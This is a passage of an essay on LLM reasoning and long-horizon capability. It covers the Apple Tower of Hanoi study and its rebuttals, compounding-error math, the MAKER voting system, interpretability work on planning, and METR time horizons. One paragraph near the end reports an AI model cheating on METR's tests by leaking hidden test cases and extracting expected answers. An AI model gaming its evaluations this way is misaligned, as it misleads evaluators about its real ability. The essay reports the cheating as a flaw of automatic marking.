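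Shojaee and colleagues then gave the models an algorithm for solving the puzzle, written in simplified code, so they only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Iman Mirzadeh, who led the study with Parshin Shojaee, told Marcus that the models' process "is not logical and intelligent".

### Which rebuttals hold

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and raised three main objections, which vary in merit.

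The strongest objection concerns River Crossing. Apple had tested the puzzle with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which has no solution, and the checker had marked the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from their revised paper and explained that six pairs need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. They kept their conclusion because most models had already collapsed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and the models typically broke a rule around the fourth.

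Lawsen also argues that the models ran out of tokens. Each move takes about 10, so the limit of 64,000 is enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. The objection is right about the largest puzzles, and Apple's revised paper leaves out everything above 12 disks. But the token limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the 255-move solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, citing one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Apple's data count against this as a general explanation, because with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

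The third objection is that Apple asked for the wrong kind of answer. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for firm statistics, but the result is unsurprising because writing this program is a standard exercise for first-year students. In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, thezvi objects on similar grounds to calling a failure to write out every move an inability to reason.

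Shojaee and colleagues answer that a program would show nothing about a model's own reasoning, because the code for these puzzles is probably in its training data. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. Marcus makes the same comparison in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He adds that code is symbolic, so a model that needs code to solve the puzzle supports his case for combining neural networks with explicit logic. The program is the better answer for anyone who only wants the puzzle solved. It shows that the model can state the method, but Apple was testing whether the model could apply the method by itself for hundreds of moves, and in early 2025 it could not.

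People also disagree about whether Lawsen's paper was serious. He credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calls the paper an "error-ridden joke" and says its creator has acknowledged this. A revised version corrects some of the arithmetic. The point about River Crossing is a known mathematical result, so it holds regardless of how the paper came about.

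Marcus acknowledges a weakness in Apple's argument: many people also fail with eight disks. He replies that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes, and that anything called AGI should at least match computers at this. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but it does not show that a model that makes a mistake after forty moves cannot reason, unless the same is true of people.

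Apple's team also tested whether chance caused the failures. An LLM normally picks each token partly at random, and over thousands of tokens an unlucky pick is likely. When the researchers switched off the randomness for R1, its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks, and it did slightly worse than before.

### How errors breed errors

The models in Apple's test followed the correct method for many moves before failing, so Sinha and colleagues suspected that they could find the correct method but failed to keep following it. To test this, they designed a task that required no planning. The model received a dictionary that gave each five-letter word in it a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

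Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without writing out any working, even the best of the first group, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, would more likely than not make a mistake within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, even though the task needed no extra knowledge and the smaller ones could already do a single step almost perfectly.

To find out why the models got worse as they went along, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose how many of these were wrong, and measured its accuracy at the hundredth turn. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because LLMs are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, so they tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. With an error-free history,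 models of more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect for 100 turns, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

So errors are not independent, and here the dependence makes the problem worse than LeCun assumed. This hardly matters in the Tower of Hanoi, where the first illegal move ruins the solution, but it matters more in work where people can accept one mistake and not twenty.

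Reasoning models did not have this weakness. At the hundredth turn, Qwen models in their reasoning mode were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This may be because their training rewards a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or because they work out each turn without looking back at their old answers. Ordinary models improved when the researchers deleted the earlier turns.

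In a final experiment, the models had to add up the numbers for many words in a single turn, and the researchers looked for the longest list each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Error rate per step implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

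Without written working, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get beyond six steps.

The last column uses LeCun's formula in reverse. If a model is right with probability *p* at each step, it can complete about ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps with success rate *s*. At a success rate of 50%, an accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps and an accuracy of 99.9% gives 693. On a test of single steps, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet would get nearly equal scores of 99.99% and 99.95%, but GPT-5 can complete five times as many steps. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that gains like this look tiny on short tests, though they can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Sinha and colleagues show that this is compatible with the exponential growth that other researchers have measured on long software tasks.

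The formula is only approximate here, because the numbers can be added in any order and a model may catch its own mistakes as it works. Sinha and colleagues also warn that real tasks involve many more possible actions than adding the next number. A model must do well on their task to handle long real tasks, but doing well does not guarantee that it can.

### A million moves without an error

If a Tower of Hanoi move were as easy as an addition, GPT-5's 2,176 steps would be enough to solve an eleven-disk tower, which takes 2,047 moves. A twenty-disk tower takes over a million. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved one with gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap, non-reasoning model. Their method corrected errors along the way, so LeCun's second assumption, that nothing corrects an error, did not apply.

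Their system, MAKER, asks the model for one move at a time. Each call gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. Because every call starts fresh, the model has no long history in which to lose its place. The error rate on single moves stayed about the same however many disks there were. Adding disks doesn't make any single move harder, which suggests that the models in Apple's test collapsed because they had to write one very long answer.

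Isolated calls are not enough, though. At an error rate of around one in a thousand, a million moves would still contain about a thousand mistakes. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts an answer only when it is three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the correct move wins a vote with a margin of *k* with probability

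1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

For *p* = 99.9%, a margin of two leaves about one wrong decision in a million, so the chance of a perfect run over 20 disks is 35%. A margin of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect run to 99.9%. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even a much longer task needs few extra votes per move.

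Voting works only if repeated tries at the same move do not go wrong together. In a trial, Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 moves twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. They also found that the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten once answers ran past about 700 tokens. MAKER therefore discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format. The full run of 1,048,575 moves contained no errors, although one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

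Sinha and colleagues had also tried voting, but it barely helped because they compared answers that each covered many steps. The more steps an answer contains, the less likely it is to be right and to match another correct answer. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of their method rises exponentially with the number of steps in each vote, so they cut the task into single moves.

MAKER shows that a system built on an LLM need not break down on long tasks. LeCun could correctly reply that his argument concerned an LLM working alone, whereas here ordinary software divides the task, counts the votes and passes on the position of the disks. But companies rarely use an LLM alone for long tasks. The more serious limitation is that the Tower of Hanoi is unusually easy to split. Every move has one right answer under the given strategy, and a short list of disks contains all the information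 the model needs. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems can be split this way. In an early experiment, they had the model split the task itself and got promising results on multiplying long numbers.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Meyerson and colleagues make much the same distinction between "insights" and "execution", and say that MAKER tests only execution. With an even number of disks, a player can solve the puzzle by rote. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, going from the first to the second to the third and back to the first. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. This rule requires no looking ahead, so making a million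 correct moves shows that a system is reliable but not that it can plan ahead.

By the same standard, failing at eight disks is poor evidence that a model cannot plan. Apple's finding that the algorithm did not help fits this reading too, because a model that already knew the method would not benefit from being told it. Shojaee and colleagues reject that explanation because supplying an algorithm did not help with the less familiar Checker Jumping either. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle was a search procedure that tries a move, continues, and backs up if it gets stuck. A model following it by hand would still have to explore many dead ends, so this did not test whether the model could carry out a finished plan.

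River Crossing is the part of Apple's study that tests planning most directly. Getting three pairs across takes only 11 moves, and a model with 99% accuracy per move would succeed 90% of the time, so compounding errors cannot explain the failures. The player has to foresee who will be left on each bank, and the models went wrong almost at once. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples, which would mean that the models relied on having seen similar solutions. That was a fair criticism of the reasoning models of early 2025. It applies less to models that solved hundreds of new planning-competition tasks in 2026, some with disguised names, although those tasks did not include River Crossing.

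Execution still matters to anyone who wants to rely on these systems, because a good plan is little use if the agent loses track of it halfway. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Marcus quotes Kambhampati's view that a failure to learn an algorithm reliably is "not a complete deal killer", since an approximation is good enough for some uses. LeCun's formula helps identify those uses by showing the risk in any task where a model writes a long, exact answer that nobody checks along the way. It doesn't show whether the model takes a later step into account when it writes the first.

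## Words and chess moves chosen in advance

The fact that an LLM writes one token at a time does not show whether it can take a later word into account when it picks an earlier one, though some sceptics infer that it cannot. People also speak one word at a time, and a speaker who says "an" has usually already chosen "accountant" or some other word that starts with a vowel.

### What happens before each word

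An LLM stores a list of numbers, called activations, for each token of the text. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, each list has 5,376 numbers, and 62 layers revise it in turn. Parts of these layers called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model uses only the last token's list to pick the next token, but it keeps the other lists and can draw on them for the rest of the text. A calculation at the end of one line of verse could therefore affect a word near the end of the next line.

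Training can favour such calculations because it improves predictions across a whole text. But the pressure to plan may be weak during basic training, when the model predicts each word of a text that someone has already written. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text supplies the correct "an" anyway. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that models face more pressure to plan when training scores them on their own output, because a bad choice then stays in the text.

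Kambhampati's group based its theoretical argument on the fixed time a model takes per token. This limits how much the model can work out before each word, but it doesn't rule out some looking ahead. Researchers have to examine the model's activations to find out whether that happens.

### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this at Anthropic with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. A single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the passages of text in which each became active. They could then trace which features had contributed to a particular word.

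Researchers asked the language model Haiku for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced the word "rabbit" back to activity at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

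The features could have been active without affecting the text, so the researchers changed them. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used its other candidate, "habit", and wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped to produce "like", three words before the rhyme, because a comparison was a good way of getting to "rabbit". Changing the features affected the last word only when the change was made at the line break.

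The researchers also inserted words that the model had not chosen. They took a feature for "green" from another poem and activated it at the line break, and did the same with "rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line didn't rhyme, but it made sense and led up to its last word. This coherence is better evidence of planning than the last word alone, since a crude intervention could force a word onto the end without making the rest of the line fit.

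The scoring may have been a little generous, because one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". A bigger limitation is that the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either Haiku did not plan or their tool missed the planning. They say the tool gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The second network also only approximates Haiku, although the researchers made their changes in Haiku itself. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

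### Looking inside a chess program

In chess, researchers have thousands of positions for which they know the best later moves. The program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search that tries out moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network takes one position and, in a single pass through 15 layers, gives a probability for each legal move. It does the same amount of calculation for every position, yet its rating on the website Lichess is over 2600.

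A network might play this well by recognising patterns on the current board. To find positions where that would not be enough, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must take it, and then gives checkmate with a rook. The knight move looks like a blunder unless the player has foreseen the rook move.

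The researchers trained a probe, a small program that predicts something from a network's activations. While Leela was choosing its first move, the probe predicted with 92% accuracy where the player's following move would land. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network filled with random numbers, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

To test whether Leela used such information, the researchers made a small change to the board in each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations at a single square with those from the altered board. This method, activation patching, shows how much the choice depends on what the network has stored at that square. Patching the square where the following move would land, in a middle layer,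 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The researchers excluded the altered square and the first move's destination from the comparison because both were bound to matter. Patching the most sensitive of the remaining 61 squares had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

One attention head often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. The researchers set that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the damage was at least as great as a fall from 50% to 18%.

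So Leela uses a later move to choose an earlier one, at least in some positions. But the puzzles were specially selected. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that it considers several lines and can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that preferences learned in training can override the network's look-ahead, so a bad move is poor evidence that the network did not look ahead.

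Leela is evidence that a network can look ahead with a fixed amount of calculation per output. It is weaker evidence about LLMs, because Leela learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's search, so its training examples already reflected looking ahead, and because looking ahead helps more in chess than in most writing.

### What other language models do

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict many features of an LLM's answer from the model's activations on the prompt, including the answer's length, its factual consistency and the characters in a story. They call this planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which needs no plan. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write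 that word, and if the same representation shapes the words leading up to it.

They tested this on open Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. The largest model they analysed this way, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose "an", while the two smallest always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Suppressing them made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the smaller models' errors. This meets both conditions, but the plan reaches only two words ahead.

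The couplet results were mostly negative, even though Ameisen had also worked on the Anthropic study. The Qwen models typically did little planning at the start of the second line and took the rhyme sound from the first line when they neared the end of the second. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before the rhyme did not help set it up. The exceptions were short phrases such as "in the night", for which the largest model sometimes had a feature for "night" active a few words early.

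In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Anthropic's. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word. The model had improvised the rhyme, so a good rhyme alone is not evidence of planning.

The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. Of 60 short programming tasks that it could solve, the researchers found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the results for the other 36 were unclear. One task was to sort pairs by their second element. As the model wrote a comma, it was already using features for the "1" that it would write eight tokens later to select that element. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead and its program failed. An earlier version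 of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, also planned, but sometimes towards a wrong formula.

Maar and colleagues are more optimistic and call this kind of planning "a universal mechanism". They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the two averages to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. In most models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. To test whether the earlier words in the second line had also changed to suit the new rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final rhyme and had the model fill in the last word. The word had the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the second line had been leading up to it.

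Part of the disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen is about where a model stores the rhyme. In most models, Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme only at the last word of the first line. Changing it there is much like giving the model a different first line, and the model could still select a rhyming word only at the end of the second. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the rhyme word and the line break after it separately. At each position, they swapped in activations from a line with a different rhyme and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme.

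| Model | New rhyme after a swap at the rhyme word | New rhyme after a swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma used the information at that position. This supports the objection to relying on probes. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. Maar and colleagues also found that the line break mattered in Gemma-3-27B and in the smaller Gemma2 9B. In Gemma2 9B, the heads that carried the rhyme had most of their influence towards the end of the second line. That is closer to planning a phrase than a whole line, and it fits the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen.

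### From a line of verse to a month of work

Ma and Rui also tried to predict coming words in ordinary text, where the signal faded quickly. By eight tokens ahead, their probes did no better than guesses based on how common each word was. A more powerful probe might have found more, and so might tests on larger models, since Hanna and Ameisen saw planning increase with model size. But even in the clear cases, such as Haiku's rabbit and the "1" in the sorting program, the planning extends only about a line ahead.

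A couplet is also easy to plan, because the required rhyme sound is fixed at the start and nothing in the next few words changes it. Someone planning a month's work has to divide it into parts, allow for facts that emerge later, and revise the plan when a colleague or customer objects. None of these experiments tests this. They undermine the argument that an LLM cannot look ahead because it writes one word at a time, but they give no reason to expect it can manage a long project.

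Models can also keep long plans as text instead of holding them entirely in their activations. A reasoning model can write out its plan before it starts, and an agent can save the plan to a file, then reread and change it days later. Researchers can measure how well this works by giving agents longer and longer jobs and checking the results.

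## Software tasks measured by how long they take people

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit group in Berkeley that tests AI agents on software tasks. The tasks take a person anywhere from a second or two to more than a day. METR uses the results to estimate each agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the agent has an even chance of finishing. Forecasters who expect AI to take over long projects rely heavily on this number, and sceptics dispute most of the steps behind it.

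### How METR calculates a time horizon

The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *The latest AI scaling graph*, which Marcus wrote with Ernest Davis, describes one of the longest. The program must match payments that arrive from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the average time for human experts is 23 hours 37 minutes, according to METR's data.

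*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR gets these times. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience, gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

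Each agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ).

The fit produces two numbers for each agent. The first, *h*, is the 50% time horizon, the task length *t* at which the formula gives exactly one half. The second, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at four hours and β at 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

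The time people take on a task serves only as a stand-in for its difficulty. In January, one of the method's main authors corrected for METR (2026) the misreading that a two-hour horizon means an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people. Stringing short tasks together also doesn't make a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

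### From minutes to hours

The first four rows below come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its task set and recalculated the horizons of older models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
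| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. An extra term had made every curve a little too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the January figures do not.

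METR's estimate of how long time horizons take to double depends on where the trend starts. It is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At the slowest rate, horizons grow nearly fourfold in a year, and at the fastest, about seventeenfold. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, as the old set gave 109 days since 2024 instead of 89. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions another common figure, four months, only as a possible acceleration in 2024.

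Some of the fast growth may come from the tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were almost no harder for the models than shorter ones. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes in 2024, and o1, released that December, had one of about 40. Models therefore passed through this easier range during the period from which METR gets its shortest doubling time. The same finding makes the later rise from one hour to twelve more impressive.

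### Ord's model and the 80% bar

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler account of the results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a person would take. This is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon would then behave like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% horizon of *h* would succeed on half the tasks of length *h*, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* would be 2^(−*t*/*h*), so its 80% horizon would be *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 of its 50% horizon.

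The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both horizons for Opus 4.5 on METR's old task set. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's curve gave 27 minutes. The table also includes GPT-5 on the old set, using METR figures copied in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and Opus 4.6 on the new set.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under Ord's model | 80% horizon on METR's curve |
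|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | roughly 1 h |

The 50% horizon, the headline figure, more than doubled from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, but the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. Anyone who needed four in five tasks to succeed could therefore give Opus 4.5 only slightly longer tasks than they could give GPT-5.

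In all three rows, the agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply, given their results on long ones. The explanation is more likely to be that some tasks suit an agent and others do not, whatever their length, than that the agent becomes steadier as it works. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks had carried the same constant risk of failure, six attempts at each would have produced all successes or all failures on fewer than one task in ten.

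A 50% horizon is therefore an average over jobs of about that length, and the chance of success on any one of them can be far from 50%. Retrying would have helped only with the third of tasks that GPT-5 sometimes passed and sometimes failed, because it always passed or always failed the rest. A user who learns which jobs an agent does reliably can get more out of it than the average suggests, but the horizon does not help identify those jobs.

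The 27 minutes may also be too low. METR's curve assumes that failures on very short tasks are extremely rare. When a strong model does fail a few, the curve becomes shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes from a 9-hour 50% horizon, so most of the gap between prediction and measurement disappears. The old fitting mistake also lowered 80% horizons, and it was still in place when METR tested Opus 4.5. The check is therefore weaker evidence against a constant failure rate than the difference between 27 and 93 minutes suggests. The short-task failures still matter for reliability, though, because users will encounter them.

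Marcus's main objection is about reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written when people panicked over the Mythos result in May 2026, he called 50% "a low bar" and pointed out that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. A calculation with Opus 4.5's old figures supports both sides. Extending METR's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, while Ord's model gives about 4 minutes, nearly forty times as long, and the existing tasks cannot settle which is closer.

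### Too few long tasks

To measure the limit of an agent's ability, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and by 2026 it had few left. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just 5 of those. No task takes longer than 30 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that just 5 of the 228 tasks reach the 16 hours that METR reported for Mythos. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. David Rein of METR wrote of the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes him and concludes that the acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

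There are so few tasks that a handful can change the result. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR thinks the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of them involve. A LessWrong post, *how to game the metr plot*, points out that in 2025 the crucial range of 1 to 4 hours contained 14 tasks on publicly known topics, so a lab could raise its score without cheating if its models got better at those topics, even by accident.

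The human times are also uncertain. METR calculates that four in five of its expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high. METR thinks that correcting for this might cut the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though it cannot exclude a cut of 60%. Even a 60% cut would leave Opus 4.6 with a horizon of nearly five hours, about eighty times GPT-4's. These objections weaken forecasts that need the exact doubling time much more than they weaken the claim that agents can now finish far longer jobs.

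### Tidy work and cheating

Witkin argues more broadly, in *Against the METR graph*, that the tasks are so artificial, and the people in the comparison so few and unrepresentative, that the benchmark shows almost nothing about replacing human workers. METR's own list of differences from real work supports his point about artificiality. A program has to be able to mark every answer, which leaves little room for judgement. The tasks involve no other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and few of the tasks have penalties for mistakes.

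METR accepts these limits and adds another. The professionals it hires start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a newcomer two hours, and someone who knows the code may need much less time. If this inflates all the times by the same factor, every horizon is too long but the doubling time is unaffected. The tidiness of the tasks is harder to correct for. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. In other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

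METR has since moved towards messier work. In September 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a budget version of an AI research contest and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on problems that a program can mark, so one would expect such a gap, and it limits what can be inferred from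 the older horizons about other work.

Another weakness of automatic marking is that an agent can pass without doing the job. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Testers can count such attempts as successes, count them as failures or discard them, and this model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated them. A cheating attempt does not show whether the agent could have solved the problem honestly, though it may well have been able to.

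### Real research jobs at OpenAI and Google

Google and OpenAI have published success rates for jobs that their researchers hand to agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these rates to calculate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions, impossible requests and faulty tools. Forecasts that extend METR's trend with a general index of AI ability give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

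Most of this gap has a known cause. Naam compares real work with an extrapolation, and he puts METR's actual 80% horizon for Mythos at 4 hours, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google one. He also cites an estimate that specialists can be up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR timed. If that full factor applies, the benchmark and workplace figures differ by a factor of between one and a half and three. The real gap is probably wider, since both companies have newer models than Mythos Preview. Still, Naam has good reason to warn against reading the benchmark's hours as hours of an experienced researcher's work.

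*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of jobs that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of jobs that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which jobs they delegate. Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Both findings can be true, as similar findings were for Opus 4.5.

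The figures also provide a second test of Ord's model. If the failure rate is constant, doubling a job's length squares the chance of success, so the success rate should have fallen from 46% to about 21%. It fell only to 35%. The kind of job mattered more than its length. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models.

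### Does finishing a long task require planning?

METR's idea of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. An agent has to remember its goal and what it has learnt, and change course, but it need not foresee the fifth problem while fixing the first. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes the horizon's growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Both are part of carrying out and repairing a plan, and LeCun's formula left them out. Longer horizons are strong evidence against his claim that errors must accumulate until a long job fails.

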